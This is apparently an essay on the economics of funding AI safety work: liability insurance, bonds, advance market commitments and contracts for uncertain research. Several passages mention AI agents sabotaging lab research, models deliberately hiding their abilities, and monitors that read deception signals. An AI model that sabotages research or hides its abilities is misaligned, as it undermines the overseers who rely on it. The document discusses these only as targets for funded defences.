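Insurance makes a lab pay part of the cost of a future accident now. If the law requires a lab to insure the full $30 million harm, and the insurer can see what the lab does, fair premiums are zero for a lab that works early, $6 million for one that plans to work late and $15 million for one that plans no work. With the cost of the work added, the lab's expected costs are $10 million, $11 million and $15 million. These equal the planner's totals, so even a lab worth $20 million works early. A lab that can afford neither the work nor the premium has to shut down.

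This fails if the insurer can't observe the work. Every lab then pays the same premium, and a fully insured lab saves nothing by being careful. Shavell showed that compulsory full insurance would then lead firms to take no care. A utility worth $200 million might skip inspections because it has a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, it would have had some reason to inspect, since an accident could cost it the $200 million.

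Available insurance cover is also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, puts the limit for a single firm at about $20 billion. It adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. The paper proposes requiring labs to insure only against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer could pay for safety research that no lab would fund alone, as American car insurers did through a joint institute for crash safety.

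No commercial insurer can cover human extinction. One proposal is that a government could still charge labs premiums for risks the market can't insure. The premiums would act as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. Labs would pay in advance, so the scheme wouldn't depend on anyone surviving the harm. An official would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and lower the premium when a lab does useful safety work.

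### Bonds posted in advance

A regulator could instead require a lab to post a bond before it begins, which the lab would forfeit if it caused harm. In the example, the bond needn't cover the full $30 million, because having $25 million at risk is enough to make the lab work early. Bonds also help a funder who can't observe effort. If a lab posts a $15 million bond that it forfeits when harm occurs, a $10 million reward brings its stake to $25 million and eliminates the rent.

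The main objection is that bonds exclude firms that have good projects but little money. Shavell describes a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 ought to be allowed to operate, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude any owner with less. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that insurance mandates can also exclude firms with few assets. Bonds also tie up capital. If a lab could earn 8 percentage points a year more elsewhere, a $25 million bond held for five years would cost it about $10 million, as much as the safety work itself.

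A bond that a lab forfeits if it causes harm doesn't deter the worst outcome, in which the lab's owners die. The regulator already holds the money, but the owners wouldn't be alive to use a refund, so the threat of losing it gives them no extra reason to avoid that outcome.

### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add to the damages an amount for the risk the lab took. The lab would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still exists and has money.

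This works better when there are more near misses per catastrophe. Suppose a type of failure causes four near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do $100 billion in harm. Adding $25 billion to the damages for each near miss would give the lab the same expected bill as full liability for the catastrophe. If there were four catastrophes for every near miss, the extra charge would have to be $400 billion, and the scheme would fail because the lab's assets would again be too small to cover the bill.

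Damages for near misses can deter a harm so severe that nobody could collect damages afterward, but only if a survivable failure is likely to come first. Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to being a catastrophe. A lab that expects to owe very large damages for a near miss has a strong reason to conceal the accident, which would deprive everyone else of the warning.

### Forfeiting capital for an uncertified release

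The payment can also depend on the lab's conduct instead of on harm. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026 draft) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. A global catastrophe would hurt both equally, so its size doesn't affect either rival's choice between leading and following. Tan proposes that whoever deploys first should post capital with an independent custodian, and lose it if the system has no independent safety certificate. The custodian can take the money as soon as the uncertified system is deployed, before a catastrophe could make collection impossible.

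Tan calculates that in a winner-takes-all race, the deposit would have to be 2D, where D is the harm to each rival, to make deployment as cautious as society wants. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the harm of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

The figure of 2D seems too high for the rule that Tan describes. The formula behind it assumes the lab pays only if the system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Under the proposed rule, a lab that deploys without a certificate always loses the deposit. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so the deposit would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, where π is the chance that the system is safe. If a survivable disaster would cost each rival $100 billion and the chance of misalignment is 10 percent, the deposit falls from $200 billion to $20 billion.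 The deposit would probably still be unaffordable if the disaster were global ruin.

Tan also recognises that a lab might willingly give up the deposit if deploying first would bring it lasting dominance. A certificate is also only as reliable as the tests it is based on.

Certification at release does little to encourage early work, because a lab can wait until shortly before release to do whatever the certifier requires. It also comes too late for dangers that arise while the lab is using the model internally. Getting the work done earlier would require the lab to forfeit its deposit if it missed an earlier deadline. In the example, a deposit slightly above $10 million is enough if the lab is certain to lose it for missing that deadline. Even a lab with $12 million, which would do nothing under ordinary liability, would then do the work early. But the custodian must be able to tell the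 real work from a cheap imitation, or the lab could get its deposit back without doing the work.

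## Which payments bring the work forward?

A funder can pay a lab to start sooner, but it can't fine the lab or make it post a deposit. The cost of an earlier start depends heavily on which event triggers the payment.

In this version of the example, the lab has $18 million in assets that a court could collect after the lab has paid for the work, and accident victims can't claim any money the funder has given the lab. As before, the work costs $10 million, there is an even chance of danger, and late work fails four times in ten.

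Early work costs this lab $10 million. Late work costs it ½ × (10 + 0.4 × 18) = $8.6 million on average, and doing nothing costs it $9 million, so the lab waits. It would need another $1.4 million to start early.

If the lab waits, there is a one in five chance that danger appears and the late work fails. Outsiders then suffer $30 million in harm, recover $18 million and bear the other $12 million themselves. Early work therefore spares them an average of $2.4 million in uncompensated harm. A funder who cares about those outsiders gains $2.4 million for a payment of $1.4 million, so the bargain is worth making. The net gain of $1 million equals the advantage of early work that the planner found.

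### Four contracts

Waiting saves the lab the $10 million cost of the work if capabilities prove harmless, but costs it an average of $7.2 million in liability if they prove dangerous. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the lab's expected advantage from waiting is $5 million minus $3.6 million, or $1.4 million.

Suppose first that the funder can prove when the lab did the work. It offers $1.4 million for work finished before anyone knows whether there is danger, and nothing for later work. With this payment, early work costs the lab $8.6 million, the same as waiting, so a slightly larger payment makes the lab prefer to work early. The lab earns no rent, and the funder is $1 million better off.

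The date of the work will often be harder to prove than the work. An arbiter who inspects a lab once, at the end, may find a complete set of safeguards without being able to tell when the lab built them. The funder must then pay the same amount S for early and late work. A lab that works early always collects S. A lab that waits collects it only if there is danger, because it won't spend $10 million on unnecessary work to earn a few million. In millions of dollars, the lab's expected cost is 10 − S if it works early and 8.6 − S/2 if it waits. Because the payment also makes waiting more attractive, S has to be at least 2.8. The funder would be paying $2.8 million to spare outsiders $2.4 million in harm, and would do better to offer nothing.

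A funder that wants to reward the lab only if its work turns out to matter could pay a bonus B for completed work if capabilities prove dangerous. This bonus can persuade a lab that would have done nothing to do the work late, but it can't bring the work forward. A lab that works early collects the bonus half the time, and so does a lab that waits, because it does the work as soon as danger appears. The expected cost is 10 − B/2 for working early and 8.6 − B/2 for waiting, so working early costs 1.4 more however large the bonus is.

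It would matter if the lab lost the bonus whenever harm followed, as in the funder's contract with the penniless lab. But the bonus would have to be $7 million and would cost the funder $3.5 million on average, which is again more than the funder gains.

The last contract pays for completed work only if capabilities prove harmless. A lab that works early collects half the time, while a lab that waits never collects because it doesn't do the work once it learns there is no danger. A payment of $2.8 million lowers the average cost of early work to $8.6 million, which is enough to bring the work forward. The funder makes this payment only half the time, so it costs $1.4 million on average.

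| The funder pays for completed work if | Smallest payment that brings the work forward ($ million) | Funder's average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The lab did it early | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The lab did it at any time | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Capabilities prove dangerous | No payment is large enough | – |
| Capabilities prove harmless | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A lab that waits is trying to avoid spending $10 million on safety work it won't need. The funder should therefore pay for early work when it turns out to have been unnecessary. This costs no more than paying for an early start date, and nobody has to prove the date. If a lab has finished the work and the danger never came, it must have started before it knew the outcome.

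This may be hard to defend in public, because the funder pays only for work that protected nobody. Suppose embarrassment makes a foundation count each dollar spent this way as two. The contract then effectively costs it $2.8 million and is no longer worthwhile. The contract also needs a date for someone to rule on whether capabilities have "proved harmless", because a model that has done no damage by then may still do some later.

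The contract also gives labs a reason to fake the work. Once everyone knows there is no danger, nobody will rely on the safeguards, so a lab that waited can claim the payment with a cheap imitation. If the imitation costs $1 million, waiting costs the lab only $7.7 million on average, so it waits. A larger payment doesn't help, because the lab can collect that with an imitation too. The contract works only if a convincing imitation costs at least $2.8 million, and that cost depends on how closely an inspector can look.

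### Why certainty discourages waiting

Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) prove a more general result in *Providing Certainty*. In their model, an agent chooses when to make a single irreversible investment while public news arrives. The principal promises in advance how her policy will respond to the news and wants the agent to invest before he has heard all of it.

Their opening example has two periods. The investment costs 6 and earns 1 in each period, so an agent who invests immediately needs an average subsidy of 4 to break even. An agent who waits one period loses that period's earnings and needs 5. Each unit of subsidy costs the principal either 1 or 2, with equal probability, perhaps because nobody knows how healthy public finances will be. Everyone learns this cost before the second period.

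If the subsidy can depend on when the agent invests, the principal should pay only when her cost of paying is low. She promises 8 if her cost is 1 and nothing if it is 2, written (8, 0). The average subsidy is 4, so the agent breaks even, and the principal's expected cost is ½ × 8 = 4.

If the subsidy can't depend on the date, this promise fails. The agent can wait to see whether the subsidy is 8 and invest only then, which earns him ½ × (8 − 5) = 1.5 on average instead of nothing. Let y₁ be the subsidy when paying is cheap and y₂ the subsidy when it is expensive. The agent invests immediately only if

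½(y₁ + y₂) − 4 ≥ ½(y₁ − 5).

The y₁ terms cancel, so raising the subsidy in the cheap case has no effect, for the same reason that the danger bonus had none. The condition reduces to y₂ ≥ 3, so the principal has to pay at least 3 in the expensive case. She can then lower the subsidy in the cheap case to 5 and still give the agent an average of 4. The expected cost of this promise, (5, 3), is ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 × 3 = 5.5.

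The principal pays 1.5 more, and the agent is no better off. Both could gain by going back to a more variable subsidy if the agent could commit to not waiting. The agent in this example doesn't mind risk, so the steadier subsidy helps only by leaving him less to learn from waiting.

The general version has any number of periods, and bad news is permanent. The best policy pays the agent less than the efficient amount if the news stays good and more if it turns bad. It also pays at least as much for early bad news as for late bad news, because an agent could learn early news by delaying only briefly. The problem can also make investment later than ideal, although Choi and colleagues construct a case in which it speeds investment up.

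These theorems assume that both sides see the same news and that the principal can fully commit to a policy. Her policy can depend on the news but not on when the agent invested. Learning whether he invested, but not when, doesn't let her design a better policy. But if the policy is a cash payment, she needs to know at least whether he invested, since a lab could otherwise take the money without doing any work.

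In the two-period example, the agent knows what his investment will earn apart from the subsidy and waits only to learn how large the subsidy will be. A lab putting off safety work is instead uncertain about capabilities, so it would still have a reason to wait if the subsidy were fixed by law. The payment for completed work, for example, is perfectly predictable but still costs the funder too much. To discourage waiting, the funder has to reduce the variation in the lab's overall result, including its loss if the work proves unnecessary.

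The general model can include this, because the news may affect the agent directly. In one example, a developer considers building a wind farm, and technical progress may make wind power more profitable. With the numbers Choi and colleagues use to illustrate the best policy, the subsidy is higher if that progress does not happen. The payment for safety work that proves unnecessary has the same pattern.

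Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs badly. A lab usually learns about its own models' capabilities before anyone else. It also helps to determine those capabilities, whereas the model assumes that nobody can influence the news. Choi and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether real policymakers provide too much certainty or too little.

### Buying something that doesn't exist yet

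An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product on terms set before anyone has developed it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed them in 2004 for vaccines against diseases of poor countries. Their main concern was what economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, it can't get that money back, so buyers can bargain the price down to the cost of production. A company that expects this doesn't invest. Developers of safety tools may face a similar problem, because only the few labs that train the most advanced models could buy the tools.

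Choi and colleagues model such a commitment. A vaccine developer has to begin research before anyone knows how serious the disease will be. If the government buys only as many doses as it wants on the delivery date, the developer has a reason to wait for news. The best promise can therefore commit the government to buying more doses than it will want. The promise can also leave the developer with more profit than it needs to take part, even if it has no private information and can pay any penalty, because starting earlier gives it a better chance of having something to sell and earning that profit. A buyer can also combine a firm order with an option. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and kept an option on 500 million more.

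The best-documented commitment is for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how it worked. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late trials, so the commitment was mainly meant to get companies to build enough factory capacity.

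Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Planners expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised X million doses a year secured X/200 of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, so each secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Each company received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on about the first 64 million doses it sold, out of the 300 million it had promised over ten years.

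The link to capacity matters because a subsidy on each dose may not give a company a reason to build a bigger factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020) analyses a commitment that pays only such a subsidy, until the fund runs out. A company with no competitors will eventually collect the whole fund even with a small factory, and a bigger factory only brings the money sooner. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the company gains nothing by building the bigger one. The analysis assumes the money sits in a locked account. If donors can spend it on something else, the commitment gives companies no incentive to invest.

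### Did the vaccine commitment work?

By 2016, companies were supplying enough doses to vaccinate more than 50 million children a year. Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries and ran the commitment, reports that coverage in the countries it supports reached 49 percent in 2019, just above the world average of 48 percent.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, put the number of lives saved by 2020 at 700,000. A later modelling study, described in Medical Xpress' *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children* (2024), projects that the total will reach almost 700,000 only by 2030, so the earlier estimate may be too high. Both figures are far below the commitment's original aim of preventing 7 million deaths by 2030.

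These estimates concern the vaccine, which children might have received even without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without it. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If it had expanded at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This evidence is useful but rests on a single comparison between vaccines for different diseases.

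The final evaluation published by Gavi used three vaccines for comparison. It concluded that the commitment had increased supply and probably coverage, although demand might have been high anyway. It found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is more critical in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020). It points out that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and argues that the commitment gave manufacturers little incentive to speed up development they had already begun. The companies didn't disclose their costs, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the price was reasonable. They also built only the capacity they had promised. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

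Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little would have been the worse mistake. By their calculation, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. The argument applies to safety work when the possible harm is many times the cost of preventing it. It doesn't apply to the lab example, where a good bargain and a bad one differ by only $1 million.

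The evidence that purchase promises lead to new inventions is weaker. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered $29.2 billion worth of COVID-19 vaccines, and the first one the programme had funded received emergency authorisation in December 2020. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, think the orders probably sped up research, but note that demand was already enormous and that the vaccines built on decades of public research. They recommend combining purchase promises with research grants, which seems right for AI safety too, since many defences against unforeseen capabilities have yet to be invented.

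### A purchase promise for safety tools

Suppose a government wants a monitor that detects AI agents sabotaging a lab's research, and promises to buy one from whoever develops it. The government has to state what share of sabotage attempts the monitor must catch, how many false alarms are acceptable and how much it may cost to run. The monitor should be tested against these requirements using the models that exist on delivery. Nobody can describe those models at signing, so the government would have to name an independent body in the contract to choose them and write the tests later.

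A product can also pass every test and still be of little use. Kremer and colleagues recommend that the country receiving a vaccine pay a small part of the price, particularly when the product is still far from completion. If no country wants the vaccine, the developer gets nothing. A government could ask labs to pay part of the monitor's price. But labs are worse judges of a safety tool's value than health ministries are of a vaccine's, because most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. A lab might refuse an effective monitor because it slows research, or buy a useless one to impress the public. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident might be a better judge.

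Paying per unit makes less sense for software, because another copy costs almost nothing. The continuing expense is adapting the monitor to new models. The government could instead pay for each advanced model that the monitor covers for a year, and set a lower price for the years after the fund runs out. Without that set price, the developer could charge far more to a lab that had come to depend on the monitor.

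The government also has to state in its promise what it will buy if sabotage never becomes a real danger. Suppose development costs $20 million and has a 40 percent chance of success. The developer breaks even if the government pays $50 million on success. If the government will buy only if the danger appears, and there is a 50 percent chance of that, the break-even payment rises to $100 million. The government's average cost is the same, but the developer can now wait for the danger to appear before spending anything. If a late start is just as likely to succeed, waiting earns the developer an average of $10 million. To get the work started early, the government has to promise a purchase even if the danger never appears.

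Finally, the government has to decide whether to reserve money for later developers. The vaccine commitment did, because its sponsors wanted competition to keep prices down. Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is still far off, reserving money this way weakens the incentive to be first. If the government wants a working monitor before a particular capability arrives, it should probably give most of the reward to the developer of the first good one.

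### Would the lab have done the work anyway?

Funding may replace money that a lab would have spent on safety anyway. In the example, a lab with $30 million in assets works early without any payment. If the funder can't tell this lab from the one with $18 million, it has to offer both $1.4 million, and paying the richer lab changes nothing. The funder loses overall if more than about 42 percent of the labs that take the money would have worked early without it.

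Paying the right lab too much causes a similar problem. If the funder covers the full $10 million, the lab with $18 million in assets is $8.6 million better off than if it had waited. It can spend that money training stronger models, which may increase the danger the funder wanted to reduce.

In a simple model of a lab's budget, the lab funds safety work until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If a funder then pays for work that protects the lab's brand or keeps it out of court, the lab can cut its own spending on that work. Outside researchers can have the same effect, because a lab that can use their results for free no longer has to produce its own.

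Some people take the objection further and argue that research that prevents small failures also removes some of the pressure to prevent large ones, because visible failures frighten labs and governments into taking safety more seriously. This is possible, but it is a weak reason to leave known faults uncorrected, because it assumes that the early failures will be mild and that people will respond to them sensibly.

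A better response is to fund work that labs have little commercial reason to do. One example is more experimental research, where the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, expects the market to underinvest. But such work is often hard to test, which also makes it hard to specify in a purchase promise.

The work that is commercially useful also changes over time. Once AI agents start causing expensive accidents, labs will want to pay for monitors that they had no reason to buy a year earlier. A funder who pays for those monitors in advance gets them a year sooner, which is worth the money only if the danger arrives during that year.

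## How should rewards and deadlines run over time?

In the examples so far, the lab made a single decision about when to work, and early work, once completed, always protected the public. But research often fails. A team might spend two years looking for a way to tell when a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, and find nothing. The funder then can't tell whether the team was idle or unlucky, or whether the problem has no solution. Before the research starts, the funder has to decide how much to pay for a solution in each year and when to stop paying.

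### Why an idle lab stays hopeful

*Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) models this problem for start-ups. An entrepreneur with no money of her own has a project that is either good or bad, and neither she nor her investor knows which. A good project has some chance of succeeding in each period if she spends the investor's money on it, while a bad one never succeeds. The investor can't see whether she spends the money on the project or on herself.

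If she works and nothing comes of it, both of them become more pessimistic. Let α be the chance that the project is good and p the chance that a good project succeeds in one period. After a failed period, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the project is good to

α′ = α(1 − p)/(1 − αp).

Suppose instead that she secretly skips a period. She knows she couldn't have succeeded without working, so she still puts the chance at α. The investor believes she worked, so he lowers his estimate to α′ when he sees no results. From then on he has to offer a reward large enough to motivate someone with those lower odds, which is more than she needs. To keep her from skipping, he has to pay her more for succeeding early. Bergemann and Hege call this extra pay a learning rent.

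A safety lab could likewise move the researchers on a funded project to a product launch for six months and truthfully report that they have found nothing yet.

### A problem that may have no solution

Suppose there is an even chance that a safety problem is solvable. A year's work costs the lab $1 million and, if the problem is solvable, solves it with probability 0.4. Anyone can check a solution, but nobody outside the lab can tell whether it did the work. The funder pays a reward only for a solution. These numbers are invented and unrelated to the earlier example. All sums are in millions of dollars.

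If the funder offers a reward for one year only, the lab's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The lab works if 0.2 times the reward is at least 1, so the reward has to be at least 5. On average, a reward of 5 just covers the lab's cost and leaves no rent.

Now suppose the funder also offers a reward in a second year. A year of failed work lowers the chance that the problem is solvable from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. The chance of success in the second year is then 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, so the second reward has to be 1/0.15 = 6.67.

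That reward tempts the lab to skip the first year. A lab that skipped would still have a 0.2 chance of success, so it would expect to make 0.2 × 6.67 − 1 = 0.33 in the second year. A lab that worked and failed expects to make nothing in the second year, because at its lower odds 6.67 only covers the cost. The first reward w₁ therefore has to satisfy

0.2w₁ − 1 ≥ 0.33,

which makes it 6.67 as well. If the funder could see the lab skip and cut the second reward to 5 in response, a first reward of 5 would be enough. The lab collects the extra 1.67 one time in five, so its learning rent is 0.33.

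### The deadline comes too early

The second year adds 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 to the chance of a solution. Its average cost is 0.8, because the lab needs the second year only if the first one fails. Society gains from the second year if a solution is worth more than 0.8/0.12 = 6.67. But the funder must also pay the rent of 0.33, so it gains only if a solution is worth more than 1.13/0.12 = 9.44. If a solution is worth 8, the funder does best to set a one-year deadline, even though society would gain from a second year.

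The rent grows quickly with the length of the contract. For a three-year contract, the same reasoning gives a reward of 9.44 in every year and a rent of 1.22. Adding the third year is efficient if a solution is worth more than 9.44, but the funder gains from it only if a solution is worth more than 21.8.

An early deadline is also hard to keep. If a solution is worth 8 and the first year ends without one, the funder can offer 6.67 for another year and gain 0.15 × (8 − 6.67) = 0.2 on average. A lab that expects this offer will wait for the extension rather than work for a first-year reward of 5.

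Watching the lab more closely may make it even harder to stop funding it. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) consider an investor who can see the entrepreneur divert the money but can't prove it in court. When she diverts it, both know they have learned nothing about the project. The project looks as promising as before, so the investor is willing to fund it again, and the entrepreneur can divert the money again. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the freedom to divert $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million. An investor who can't see how the money is used grows more pessimistic with every failure and eventually stops funding the project, whether or not the entrepreneur diverted the money.

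In that draft, the benefit of being sure to stop always outweighs the learning rent, so the less informed investor funds the project more generously. The result assumes that the investor can't commit to a stopping date and that the project has no natural end, so it doesn't imply that funders should avoid inspecting labs. Bergemann and Hege note that the advantage disappears when the time limit is short enough. The published article, *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005), finds that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can observe the entrepreneur.

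### Who pays while the research is under way

In the example, the lab pays for its own research and is rewarded only at the end. Many funders instead pay as the work proceeds, which gives the lab another reason to delay, because solving the problem ends the funding.

Suppose the funder gives the lab $1 million at the start of each year until it solves the problem, and the lab can divert the money to something it values equally. The second reward is still 6.67, but the lab now expects to get 1 from the second year, whether it does the research or diverts the grant. It works in the first year only if

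0.2w₁ + 0.8 × 1 ≥ 1 + 0.2 × 6.67.

The left side is what the lab expects to earn from honest work in both years. The right side is the diverted first grant plus the second-year reward at the better odds. The first reward has to be 7.67, so the rewards now fall over time. Of the 7.67, the lab would need 5 even if there were only one year. Another 1.67 compensates it for its private optimism, and the last 1 makes up for the grant it loses by succeeding early. Bergemann and Hege's general formula divides the entrepreneur's share in the same way.

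They proved that her share falls steadily over time if she values future money almost as much as present money. If she is very impatient, it can rise at first. They point to venture capital, where founders' stakes shrink with each round of funding. This fits the theory, but the stakes would shrink anyway because the company issues new shares to raise money.

Funding stops even earlier when the investor commits to only one period at a time. Each period's expected return must then be at least twice the funding, half to repay the investor and half to keep the entrepreneur from diverting the money. Funding therefore ends while the project is still twice as likely to be good as it would be at the efficient stopping point. A long-term contract can keep the project going longer because the investor takes a larger share of early successes and accepts losses later.

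*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion about rewards. In one form of its best contract, the agent pays a fee to join and then earns a bonus for success that rises until the deadline. The agent pays for his own work, so he doesn't lose a grant by succeeding early. He also prefers to have money sooner, which discourages him from waiting. If the lab in the example paid for its own work and valued next year's dollar at 90 cents, it would need a reward of only 6.50 in the first year and 6.67 in the second. If the funder advanced the money instead, the same lab would need 7.40 in the first year, and the rewards would again fall from the first year to the second.

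The funder in the two-year example could charge the lab a joining fee of 0.33, recover the whole rent and fund the second year whenever it was efficient. A leading AI lab could easily pay such a fee, but a small research group might not have the money. Halac and colleagues' main model has no limited liability, but projects still end too early because only the agent knows how able he is. The principal cuts the less able agent's project short to pay the abler one less. If the principal knew the agent's ability or could observe his effort, the project would run for the efficient length of time.

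They also describe an equivalent contract in which the agent receives payment in advance and then pays a penalty for every period without success. The penalty rises over time and jumps at the deadline. Publishers similarly pay an author an advance and demand it back if the book doesn't arrive. For safety research, this would mean fining a lab that may have worked hard on an impossible problem, and few labs would sign without a large payment at the start.

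Falling payments are again the better choice when experts want to stay employed. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm that relies on an expert who wants the job to last and knows more than the firm about how much work the project needs. The best contract combines a deadline with payments that decline as the deadline approaches.

### When better AI makes later research easier

The calculations above assume that the lab is equally productive in both years. But Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers suggests that some safety research is becoming much cheaper. Suppose, then, that everyone expects better AI to double the lab's productivity in the second year. If the problem is solvable, a year's work then solves it with probability 0.8 in the second year, instead of 0.4. The lab again pays for its own research and doesn't discount the future.

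After a failed first year, the chance that the problem is solvable is still 0.375. The chance of success in the second year is 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, so a reward of 1/0.3 = 3.33 is enough to cover that year's cost of 1. A lab that skipped the first year would expect to gain 0.5 × 0.8 × 3.33 − 1 = 0.33 in the second, the same as before, so the first reward stays at 6.67. The reward has to halve in the second year because productivity doubles.

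Suppose the funder instead keeps the flat reward of 6.67 that worked when productivity was constant. A lab that works in both years expects

(0.2 × 6.67 − 1) + 0.8 × (0.3 × 6.67 − 1) = 1.13.

A lab expects 0.4 × 6.67 − 1 = 1.67 from waiting for the better tools, so it waits. The funder could remove the incentive to wait by raising the first-year reward to 9.33. A flat reward would have to be 20 in both years to do the same.

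| Situation | Reward in year 1 | Reward in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pays for its own work | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| The same, but the lab values next year's dollar at 90 cents | 6.50 | 6.67 |
| Funder advances the money | 7.67 | 6.67 |
| Lab pays for its own work, and productivity doubles in year 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The lab may be right to wait, though. If productivity doubles, working in the first year raises the total chance of a solution only from 40 to 44 percent and adds 0.8 to the average cost. If a late solution is worth 10, early research is efficient only when a solution one year earlier is worth at least 12. The funder also has to pay the rent, so it gains from early research only if the earlier solution is worth at least 13.7. A falling reward makes sense when the danger may arrive between the two dates. If it won't, the funder can wait for the better tools and offer 2.50 for a solution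 in the second year.

If a prize for safety research stays open at a fixed amount for many years, labs have a reason to wait, because better AI will make the research easier. To get early work, the funder has to publish a schedule of declining prize amounts at the outset, which requires forecasting how fast research will get easier. If tools improve faster than the prize falls, labs will still wait.

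### Milestones that only the lab can see

A funder can divide a long project into stages but may not be able to tell when the lab has finished one. For example, researchers might first have to find the internal signals that accompany deception in a model, then build a monitor that reads them. The funder can test the monitor but may have to trust the lab's claim that it has found the signals.

In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) derive the best contract for a project with two such stages. The agent can divert the funder's money, and the funder can verify only the finished product. Everyone knows from the start that the project is feasible, so nobody grows pessimistic. Stopping the project is always wasteful in itself, so the funder threatens it only to keep the agent working.

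A single-stage project should have a deadline and a reward that falls as the deadline approaches. With two stages, a fixed deadline works badly because a lab that falls behind gives up. Suppose each stage takes one breakthrough, a quarter's work costs 1 and has a 40 percent chance of producing the next breakthrough, and the finished product earns 8. With three quarters left and no breakthrough, the lab expects to gain 0.41 by carrying on. With two quarters left and still no breakthrough, it would expect to lose 0.12, so it stops trying, although it may keep taking the money.

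The funder would like to end the project at that point. But if it announces that it will cut off any lab that hasn't reported the first breakthrough by then, a lab that hasn't made the breakthrough will claim that it has. False reports are common enough to worry about. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had come across them.

Their solution guarantees funding until a soft deadline, when the funder asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If so, the agent gets a short, fixed time to finish. Otherwise, the agent goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at any moment. An agent who makes the breakthrough on probation reports it at once and gets the same short time to finish.

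An agent without the breakthrough gains little by falsely reporting it, because it would then have to complete both stages in the time allowed for one. An agent with the breakthrough wants to report it, because probation could end the project before the product is finished. The end of probation has to be random, because agents who knew the date would again be tempted to lie just before it. The funder can draw the date in secret at the start.

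Green and Taylor don't know of any funder that openly sets random deadlines, though they think vague rules about late progress reports have a similar effect. A public agency would probably find it hard to defend ending a promising safety project by a secret random draw. Their other advice is easier to follow. The funder benefits from making reports slightly burdensome to file and from a first stage that is moderately harder than the second.

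Labs can also misreport setbacks. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a contractor can hide idleness by reporting a setback that never happened, or by not reporting a real one until it is useful as an excuse. The best contract again has a soft deadline, along with a bonus for early delivery. After a setback late in the project, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling the project and granting the shortest extension that leaves a chance of finishing.

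These contracts assume that the funder sets the terms. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), the terms are set by a start-up that wants its funding to last as long as possible. If the project looks promising, the start-up commits only to announcing when the project is complete. It adds an interim deadline, at which it will disclose a missed milestone, only if the investor would otherwise refuse to begin. A funder eager to work with a famous lab should therefore expect the lab's draft contract to include few dates on which the lab must report missed milestones.

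### Paying for failure

Bergemann and Hege's contract pays the entrepreneur only for success. If a failed project leaves something of value, such as equipment or partial results, the investor should keep all of it. An entrepreneur who does no work is certain to fail, so giving her a share would reward her for being idle.

Gustavo Manso's 2011 model leads to different advice. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) summarises it as a two-period problem in which a principal (here, the funder) wants an agent (the lab) to explore a risky option, and may have to pay it for failing. The danger is that the lab will work hard on a familiar method instead of trying a new one.

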